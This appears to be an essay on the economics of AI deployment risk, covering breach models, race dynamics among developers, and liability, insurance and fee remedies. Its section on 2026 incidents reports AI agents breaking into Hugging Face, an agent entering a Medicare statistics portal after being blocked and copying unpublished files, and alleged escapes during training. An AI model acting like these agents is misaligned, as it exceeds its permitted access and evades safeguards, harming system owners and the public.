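Anthropic's share prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Prospectuses list every danger that might later lead to a lawsuit, so the warning does not mean that the company considers the risk large, but it does show that the company is not deploying AI out of ignorance of the risk.

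### When a breach also harms outsiders

Companies that buy AI systems face a milder version of the same problem. In Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, a firm decides how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

where θ is the system's capability, μ is how well prepared the firm is to use it, and λ is how costly a security breach would be. The first two terms are the value of the AI minus the growing cost of reorganising the business around it. The third is the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage. More capable systems do more damage in this model because Choi assumes that firms give them wider access to data and more authority to act, without controls that keep pace.

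With no danger of a breach, the firm would choose α = θ + μ. If breaches are costly enough to make security spending worthwhile, it chooses

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

which is lower. In some cases a better system even leads the firm to deploy less. With Choi's settings for healthcare, raising capability from 0.5 to 2 reduces deployment from 1.50 to 1.00, because the extra danger outweighs the extra output.

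A breach can also hurt customers, business partners and the public. Suppose that outsiders lose e dollars for every dollar the firm loses. A regulator who can limit deployment, but cannot set the firm's security spending, should replace the 2 in the formula with 2 + e. Choi's results for four industries are as follows, with deployment measured on an index and not as a percentage:

| Industry | Outsiders' loss per dollar lost by the firm | Deployment with no risk | Firm's choice | Best for society |
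|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $0.30 | 4.00 | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | $0.50 | 4.00 | 1.98 | 1.22 |
| Finance | $1.00 | 4.00 | 1.84 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | $1.50 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

In this model, a bank deploys less than half of what it would without any risk, but still seven times the best level for society. A firm that is visibly limiting deployment may therefore still be deploying too much. The best level for society is so low partly because the regulator can't set the bank's security spending. If it could, the best level would be 0.53, about twice as high.

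These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not measure real industries. Choi scales the cost of a breach to IBM's data, but no dataset records how much authority firms give to more capable systems. The result no longer holds if firms limit each system to the data and powers required for its task. Choi prefers such controls to a cap on deployment because they let firms use more AI safely.

The model covers ordinary breaches, where the firm's loss grows with everyone else's. In a catastrophe, the firm can lose no more than its own value, while outsiders' losses keep growing. At Choi's settings for finance, the best level of deployment falls to zero once outsiders lose about 1.2 times as much as the firm. In the $100 trillion example, they lose 99 times as much as the developer.

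### The incidents of 2026

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted about two and a half days and did little direct damage. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and it reported no effect on its customers' other models and data. Its investigators had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions to find this out.

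TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, chose not to sue. He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). It later proposed to invest $100 million in Hugging Face, but Infobae's *Qué es Hugging Face, la empresa que compró Nvidia* (2026) reports that the talks ended early. The investment would not have been compensation, because OpenAI would have received something in return. Public reports mention no other payment.

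Nvidia announced in September that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, nearly three times the company's 2023 valuation. Asianet Newsable's *The OpenAI Agent Breach That Led To Nvidia's $13B Hugging Face Deal* says the break-in helped convince Hugging Face it needed a richer owner. Hugging Face's owners have done well, but the sale price doesn't measure the damage from the break-in, and another victim might not have found a buyer.

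Two lawsuits followed, neither from Hugging Face. In September a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026) reports that lawyers told CNBC this was the first public case to hold a developer responsible for an incident caused by AI systems acting on their own. The group says it had to divert staff to explain the incident to regulators and the public, and it wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*.

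California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that people and organisations that use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

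The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $400,000. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting, for example, the number of customers misled. Such penalties go to public funds, not to the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

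In Australia the public bore most of the losses. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered an old portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, after the site blocked its access to some data. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the data were totals without personal details, and that this was one of at least four intrusions into Australian government sites. OpenAI noticed in August and told the government in September, through a general email address. The government then had to pay for an urgent review.

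OpenAI apologised before a parliamentary committee. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI was not expected to face consequences for an intrusion that the prime minister described as minor. The government instead promised new rules for future cases. These include compulsory reporting and a regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report such breaches.

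The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic's prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do unintentionally, according to Hindustan Times. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state's attorney general said in September his office was also examining Anthropic. However, an Anthropic executive told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

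OpenAI bore some of the losses, even where it faced no legal penalty. It had to strengthen its test environments and defend itself in court, and in September it held back the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. A lost product launch can easily cost a company more than a fine. But the money OpenAI lost did not go to the people whose systems its agents had entered.

### From small harms to catastrophe

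These incidents are evidence of how well developers control and monitor their systems. OpenAI says it learned of the July break-in from Hugging Face, and it took about two months to notice the one in Australia. A company that finds out so late would have little chance of stopping a fast-moving disaster. OpenAI's monitoring then improved. According to California's complaint, the company detected an escape on 20 September within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before anyone stopped it.

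The incidents provide much less evidence about how likely a disaster is. If 80 losses of control had passed without a catastrophe, standard statistics would put the chance of catastrophe per incident below about 4%, with 95% confidence. But 4% is twice the limit society should accept in the $100 trillion example, and a deployment could involve many incidents. At 4% each, 20 incidents would bring the chance of at least one catastrophe to more than one half. The calculation also assumes that future systems will fail in the same ways as present ones, and more capable systems may do more damage when they escape.

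Hugging Face detected the intruders itself, nobody has confirmed a leak of personal records, and the Australian government is rewriting its laws within months. This is reasonable evidence that institutions can handle the harm today's systems cause, but apologies, lawsuits and new laws cannot repair a catastrophe.

The small cases also suggest that a developer would bear little of a large loss. Even when everyone knew which company was responsible and the damage was modest, the victims had received no reported compensation by December 2026. A catastrophe would produce far larger claims against a company with the same assets, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the damages could be too large to insure.

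### How widely the benefits spread

The same formula works for any group of people. If the poorer half of humanity receives 5% of the $2 trillion benefit but would suffer half of the $100 trillion loss, it should refuse any risk above 0.2%, a tenth of the limit for society as a whole. A deployment can therefore pass the test for society while billions of people have good reason to object to it. If everyone's share of the benefit matched their share of the loss, they would all have the same limit of 2%.

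Some of the benefit already reaches people who never use AI. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all venture capital in the United States. Half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California is therefore suing a company that helped improve its finances. Australia's government had to deal with the Medicare intrusion without a comparable financial gain.

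Pension funds spread the profits further. Marta Khomyn argues in DT Next that most investors can no longer avoid sharing in AI's risk, because a few technology companies make up so much of the stock market. A saver whose pension depends on the whole economy should want developers to be careful, since a catastrophe would ruin all her investments, not only her AI shares. But she will have little say at Anthropic, where a single share held by a company of the seven founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

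OpenAI's leaders emphasise access more than profits. Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that a future in which many people hold power over AI is safer, because more of the world can then help build defences. They compare these defences to seat belts and traffic laws, which made cars safe enough for general use. Wide access increases what users gain, but the comparison with cars fails for irreversible harm.

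Other proposals would share the profits directly. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. Suppose the developer in the example had to give half of its $200 billion to the poorer half of humanity. The risk it would accept falls from 20% to 10%, because it has less to gain and just as much to lose. The limit for the poorer half rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. Both move towards 2% but remain far from it.

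If such a promise applied only to profits above 1% of world output, which is more than $1 trillion a year, the developer in the example would owe nothing and would still accept a 20% risk. But a promise to give up more would also make developers more reluctant to release useful products whose dangers are small. California's demand is more targeted, since OpenAI would give up only the profits from practices that a court found unlawful.

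Actual commitments are far smaller. Anthropic has pledged $200 million for research with governments on how AI changes economies and societies, which is about 1.2% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The pledge does not give the public a share of the profits.

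## Does competition push responsible developers to deploy too early?

Competition can push a developer to deploy earlier even if it cares about strangers as much as about its own profits. If it waits, it may lose its lead to a rival. A catastrophe would hurt it just as badly if a rival caused it, so the fear of catastrophe may give it no reason to wait. And when several well-meaning developers judge the danger separately, the most optimistic of them determines when everyone is exposed to the risk.

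### When caution costs the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

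A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

A team that gives up a little safety becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Each team keeps cutting until the two effects balance. Capabilities range evenly from 0 to μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than taking risks. If no team knows how capable any of the n teams is, including itself, they all choose

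s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team wins and needs to cut safety only far enough to stay ahead. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, because at that level the runner-up would gain too little from winning to justify the extra risk of overtaking. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% risk of disaster.

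Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ is 2, which means that the best possible team is ahead of the worst by twice the cost of full safety:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

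In this model, the risk rises with more teams and more enmity between them. It also rises when teams know one another's capabilities, because a team with a rival close behind knows that being careful could let the rival overtake it. In 2013 the no-knowledge case was fairly realistic, since nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. Companies can now compare one another's released models, which puts them closer to the case where capabilities are known.

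Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If μ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Later models also disagree about whether adding competitors makes the race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more companies shifts resources towards speed and makes a disaster more likely once someone succeeds. But *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) had found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that further ones make the players less reckless. Polborn worked on both papers, so the difference probably comes from how each one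 models the race, and neither is enough on its own to justify merging AI companies.

Polborn's earlier model is more worrying for responsible developers. All players end up choosing the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, so a careful developer behaves just like a careless one. Only the most reckless player determines which levels can last.

### When the loss is the same whoever causes it

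Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concentrates on the last step of the race, when two developers could each deploy a system. The system is worth V if it works, which happens with probability π. If it fails, each developer loses D. Deploying it costs I, and the developer that comes second gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

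Letting the rival go first: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. When a developer compares the two options by subtracting one from the other, the loss drops out. Suppose that V is 100, π is 80%, I is 10 and the winner takes everything:

| | Loss D = 200 | Loss D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Going first | 80 − 40 − 10 = 30 | 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 |
| Letting the rival go first | 0 − 40 = −40 | 0 − 200 = −200 |
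| Advantage of going first | 70 | 70 |

In the right-hand column, a developer deploys even though it expects to lose 130, because it would lose 200 if its rival deployed first. If neither deployed, both would get 0.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which developers deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. In the example, this range runs from 12.5 to 62.5 when D is 200, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when D is 1,000. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the race irrational for the group in more cases without slowing it. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors reach a similar result when the number of companies passes a critical level. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that companies may as well try to win because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part.

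One of Tan's remedies would make a developer bear part of the loss alone. The developer would put up a deposit before deploying and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Its rival would pay nothing, so this loss wouldn't cancel out in the comparison. Tan's formula sets the deposit at 2D, where D is the loss each of the two players would suffer from global ruin. Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much, but expects smaller deposits to deter some deployments.

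In the formula, the developer pays only if the system fails, but under the proposal an uncertified developer loses its deposit whether or not the system fails. If the forfeit were certain, the deposit would only need to equal the expected loss to both players. With D at 200, the deposit would be 80 instead of 400, which makes the remedy more practical than Tan suggests.

The other remedy is to share the prize. Developers deploy no earlier than society would want if the second to arrive receives at least

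S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

This comes to 44% when D is 200 and 49% when it is 1,000. At 50%, nobody gains anything by going first.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tested a different kind of sharing in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. If the winner gives half its profits to causes that every company values as much as its own profits, the effective enmity halves. The leader that was 0.3 ahead then accepts a 40% risk of disaster instead of 70%. Companies could be persuaded to join if the promise took effect only once all their competitors had signed it. But the paper acknowledges that a company that wins a prize this large might have enough power to disrupt any legal case against it. This problem is worst in the situation Tan describes, where the winner dominates everyone else.

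### Whether the rival would wait too

Tan's table leaves out the case in which both developers wait. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include it and reach a different conclusion about large losses. In their model for RAND, a US research organisation, two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. The country that arrives first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. A careful country has a probability x, below one half, of beating an accelerated one. Mutual restraint is stable if

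(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left-hand side is what a country gains on average by accelerating while its rival stays careful. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, so that this gain is 24. One country's payoffs are then:

| | Cost c = 10 | Cost c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, the rival is careful | 74 | 44 |
| It is careful, the rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |
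| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both were careful. When c is 40, the game is a stag hunt, in which each country does best by copying its rival. It is then stable for both to be careful, but also for both to accelerate.

In this model, c also cancels out. If the rival accelerates, the country gains 24 by accelerating too, whether c is 10 or 40. The two papers therefore differ mainly over what a developer may assume about its rival. Tan replies that Abraham and her colleagues describe the time before a race begins, while Tan's model starts with the race under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given.

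A developer will rarely be certain either way. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. With the payoffs in the table, being careful is the better choice if

q × c > 24

because caution avoids the catastrophe only if the rival is careful too. When c is 40, a country needs to be more than 60% confident in its rival. When c is 240, 10% is enough. Tan's result is the special case in which q is exactly zero. With any real chance that the rival will wait, a large enough loss does deter, so Tan's claim that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference is too strong.

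Both governments must still believe that the loss is that large. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing already implies that it is. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race could provoke a war between great powers or end in loss of control. The paper concludes that the states face a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that even the first developer to reach AGI may not gain a decisive advantage. In the RAND model, this would narrow the gap between A and B and so reduce the temptation to defect.

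Rivals can also react to each other during a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is intermediate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, and when it is high, constant racing is not stable. Unlike in Tan's model, a company that pauses can rely on its rival's own fear of disaster.

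However, companies that care only about profit may not slow down until the risk is very high. Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year when both companies race, and that safety research moves at 60% of their top speed. Racing then adds eight percentage points to yearly growth, compared with keeping pace with safety research. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the two companies do better by keeping pace only if racing carries a hazard rate (the chance of disaster in a given period, if none has happened yet) of at least 8% a year. At that rate, disaster becomes more likely than not within nine years. Companies that counted the harm to everyone else would slow down at a much lower risk.

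Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a hidden lead before its rival responds. The 2013 result that knowledge is dangerous seems to contradict this, but it comes from a model in which teams choose their safety level only once, so they can know how close the race is but can't respond to a rival's move. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic for companies that can change course every month. Abraham and colleagues likewise find that the threat of retaliation can support restraint over many rounds if each side can detect cheating.

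### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers could deploy too early even if none of them wanted to win. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who care only about the common good, each of whom can take an action that affects everyone. If each follows her own judgement, someone will take the action more often than is best.

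Suppose deploying an AI system would do more harm than good, and each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them deploys is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten developers, it is 65%. If the five decided by majority vote, the chance would be below 1%.

Developers who read the same research and run the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes. This lowers the 41% toward 10%, but also makes voting less useful. If all five always made the same mistakes, they would deploy the harmful system 10% of the time under either rule.

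The proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support this principle, and reports that the philosophers concede this. The same arithmetic also applies to vetoes. If each of the five developers could veto a good system, and each had a 10% chance of misjudging it, there would be a 41% chance that at least one blocked it. For ordinary inventions, wrongly blocking a good one may well do more harm than wrongly releasing a bad one. But if a system might cause a catastrophe, developers could reconsider a veto after another year of evidence, while they might not be able to undo the catastrophe.

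If a responsible developer is about to deploy while others with similar systems hold back for safety reasons, it should suspect that it has underestimated the danger, a mistake that well-meaning developers can also make. It can draw this lesson without accepting a general rule.

### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

Many developers defend their work on the grounds that someone less careful would otherwise do it. The post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the usual version, in which the someone may be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or, most often, China. Tan's model gives the argument a precise form. If a developer believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, it gains an extra reason to go first, equal to

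D × (π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls this the saviour premium. If D is 1,000 and the developer believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 170. Fear of catastrophe, which previously cancelled out of the comparison, now pushes the developer towards deployment, so the people most worried about catastrophe can be the most eager to race.

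A careful developer can reduce the risk of catastrophe by deploying before a less careful rival. Suppose the careful developer's system carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and the rival's would carry 10%. If the rival is certain to deploy unless the careful developer does so first, deploying halves the risk. But if there is only a 40% chance that the rival would deploy, waiting carries a 4% risk, so deploying increases the risk.

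The careful system must also replace the rival's. If the rival deploys anyway, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14.5%, compared with 10% from the rival alone. Deploying the careful system lowers the total risk only if it cuts the rival's chance of deploying from 100% to below 53%. Winning most of the customers may not achieve this, since the rival can still use its system internally.

The case for hurrying also depends on the length of the developer's lead, and it is strongest when the lead is short. A developer that is a year ahead could spend most of that year on testing and still deploy first, while one with no lead can't be confident of being first. For the developer with the long lead, the argument supports building the system but not releasing it as soon as it is ready.

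Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion about states. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. States are most tempted to race when they are almost level. With a wider gap, the leader may do best to pause while the other state races, because the leader is likely to win even at the slower pace. The other state still takes the 15% risk by racing. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the 15% is an estimate based on expert surveys.

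Joining a race can also change how careful the other developers are. Suppose the careful developer keeps its rival out half the time. If the rival's behaviour doesn't change, the total risk falls slightly, from 10% to 9.75%. But if the pressure makes the rival cut corners, raising its own risk to 15%, the total becomes 12.1% and the careful developer has done harm. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that the influence can also be good, because a company's commitment to slow down can lead its competitors to slow down too if they believe it.

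A developer's opinion of its own carefulness is weak evidence. Tan points out that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have each justified their companies' work partly by the belief that they would handle AI more safely than others. They cannot all be the safest. Their rivals may be worse, but a developer that relies on this argument should be able to name the rival, estimate how far behind it is, and explain how its own deployment would stop the rival's deployment or improve it.

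### How developers behaved in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is direct evidence for the fifth premise, because a company that presents itself as responsible made its caution depend on its lead over competitors. The revision doesn't show that Anthropic has since deployed a system it would otherwise have held back.

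Evidence from the summer of 2026 suggests that developers sometimes slow down despite competition. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests.

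These decisions show that a company can hold back unilaterally despite competition. They are weaker evidence that a company would give up its lead for the public good, because the summer pauses lasted only weeks and OpenAI was already facing political and legal trouble over its agents. Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", will not slow the race unless it changes the developers' own payoffs. OpenAI's pauses are compatible with this, since much of the damage to its reputation fell on OpenAI alone and wasn't offset by equal damage to its rivals. The pauses also fit the simpler explanation that its managers saw a danger and stopped, and an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more.

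Amodei's call in September to pace frontier AI development was an attempt to change what rivals expect of one another. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in supporting it. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, says common rules relieve companies of pressure to sacrifice safety. A company could want both protected profits and less pressure, so its support for regulation is weak evidence of how responsible it is.

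Statements of support should make each company somewhat more confident that the others would wait. In the example with a cost of 40, however, that confidence has to exceed 60%, and a company gives up very little by publicly endorsing a slowdown. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports a more concrete step. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This is a small example of one developer influencing another, and outside inspection would make any later agreement to slow down easier to trust.

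If California's lawsuit led a court to order OpenAI alone to change its practices, OpenAI's systems would become less dangerous. But its competitors could use the time to catch up or move further ahead, unless they expected the same treatment.

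## Can liability, insurance and fines make developers bear the risk?

A general rule of liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it, would apply to every developer, unlike a court order against OpenAI alone. A developer that expects to pay for an accident has a financial reason to prevent it.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $50 billion accident from 5% to 1%. It reduces the expected harm by $2 billion, so it is worth its cost to society. A company that would have to pay for the accident has reason to buy the safeguard, because it spends $1 billion to save an expected $2 billion, but a company that would pay nothing has no financial reason to. With liability, the company's own engineers can look for the cheapest way to prevent the accident, and nobody in government needs to know that the safeguard exists.

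Economists have shown that liability would lead companies to take exactly the right amount of care under ideal conditions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that these conditions include rational companies with perfect information, courts that work as the law intends, and companies that can pay for the harm they cause.

### The loss that nobody can pay

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it doesn't own enough to pay what a court orders. The developer in the earlier example is worth $1 trillion, and its system could cause a loss of $100 trillion. A safeguard that lowers the chance of that loss from 5% to 1% is worth $4 trillion to society. The developer would pay at most $40 billion for it, because it can lose only the $1 trillion it owns.

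Liability gives a developer a financial reason to prevent an accident that would bankrupt it, but not to reduce the damage if it would go bankrupt anyway. For example, an emergency shutdown might cut the damage from $100 trillion to $10 trillion without making the accident any less likely. Society would benefit, but the developer would gain nothing financially because it would still go bankrupt.

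Even $1 trillion overstates what victims could collect. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*), and its value rose to about $2 trillion on the first day of trading (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Most of that value reflects expected future profits, which a catastrophe would wipe out. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, by thezvi's account, and expected about $79.4 billion from the sale. Together these sums are about 0.2% of the loss in the example, and suppliers and lenders would claim some of the money. The prospect of losing $2 trillion in market value can still deter shareholders, but the lost value could not be used to compensate victims.

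Limited liability protects the shareholders further, because they can lose only what they invested. An opinion article in Common Dreams calls this a privilege that states grant on the assumption that someone will insure, regulate or compensate for the harm. The article suggests making executives personally liable, under civil and criminal law, if they certify a model as safe without due care. The penalty only has to outweigh what an executive personally gains from deployment, so she doesn't need to own $100 trillion for it to work. However, the threat might scare her away from useful products with small risks.

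Victims must also prove who harmed them. Hugging Face had detailed records, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. A court would find it much harder to assign blame for a pathogen that someone designed with several companies' models. In negligence cases, victims must also show that the company was careless. Trout has argued for making developers strictly and exclusively liable, which means that they alone would pay, even without proof of carelessness. Victims would still have to show which system caused the harm.

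After an extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit or hear it. Investors also have no financial reason to prepare for that outcome because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

### Damages for near misses

One remedy is to charge developers for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a harm is correlated with risks that nobody could insure. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) summarises and criticises the proposal.

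The developer in the example keeps 10% of the benefit, so it needs to bear only 10% of the loss, or $10 trillion. It would already lose its own $1 trillion value in a catastrophe, so the other $9 trillion must come from damages. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the developer should pay $9 billion for each near miss. At a 2% risk of catastrophe, it would expect 20 near misses, costing $180 billion in total. The 2% chance of losing its $1 trillion value adds an expected loss of $20 billion. Together, these equal its $200 billion gain, so it would stop at the same level of risk as society would.

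The method fails if near misses are rare. If only five occur for every catastrophe, the damages for each near miss would have to be $1.8 trillion, more than the developer owns. Weil's proposal therefore suits dangers that grow out of frequent smaller failures, such as agents escaping from test environments, but offers little protection against a disaster that comes without warning.

Trout makes four objections. Such damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Suitable near misses might be hard to find. Courts would estimate the correlation inconsistently and without using all the available information. And because the signal to developers would be so noisy, investing in a strong legal team might be less risky for them than investing in a safer system.

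The objection about estimates is the most serious. A jury that assumed 100 near misses for every catastrophe would award $90 billion in damages for the Hugging Face break-in, while a jury that assumed 10,000 would award $900 million. The 80 or so losses of control that California alleges are too few to show which estimate is right. Damages on this scale would also give developers a strong reason not to look for near misses or report them, so the proposal would need compulsory reporting to work.

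### When insurers make companies more careful

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay before any accident happens. If the premium depends on the risk, a developer saves money as soon as it makes its system safer.

But insurance can make companies less careful, because someone else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. In a 2025 paper, Trout examines when insurers do enough to overcome it. Insurers can inspect a company, make cover conditional on safety standards, and leave part of every loss with the company. They have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. But critics have found that some insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the paper.

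According to Trout, insurance helps most when a catastrophe would hurt people who never bought the product. Customers have much less reason to punish a company for endangering strangers than for selling them a faulty product. People also tend to be most overconfident about rare disasters, and a young industry of optimistic founders is especially prone to overconfidence.

In the $100 trillion example, compulsory insurance cover of $9 trillion at a fair price would have the same effect as Weil's damages. At a 2% risk, the developer would pay a premium of 2% of $9 trillion, and it would have no reason to accept a higher risk. Cover of $3 trillion would reduce the risk it accepts from 20% to 5%.

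No insurer has $9 trillion. An insurer with $500 billion is also judgment-proof beyond that amount, so it has reason to charge only for the $500 billion it can lose. That much cover would reduce the risk the developer accepts from 20% to about 13%.

Trout concludes that an effective insurance scheme will not form unless governments require it. The rule should apply only to catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude, and should lead a few large developers to form a single specialised insurer. Trout would prefer a mutual, owned by the companies it insures, and would ban pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they cover. A single insurer has no competitors to undercut, and the members of a mutual have reason to check one another's work because they share the cost of claims.

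However, a mutual's money comes mainly from the developers themselves. A careful developer's assets can help pay claims against a careless one, but even five members worth $1 trillion each would cover only a twentieth of the loss. The members would also share an interest in keeping premiums low. A mutual is therefore more useful for inspecting developers than for compensating victims.

### A risk-based fee

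A government could charge developers for the risk of a disaster even if nobody could pay for the damage. In Trout's 2024 proposal, every developer that trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power must join a state scheme and pay a fee for each training run. The state promises to cover the damage from a disaster. Like any company, it could not do so after an extinction, but it would already have collected the fee.

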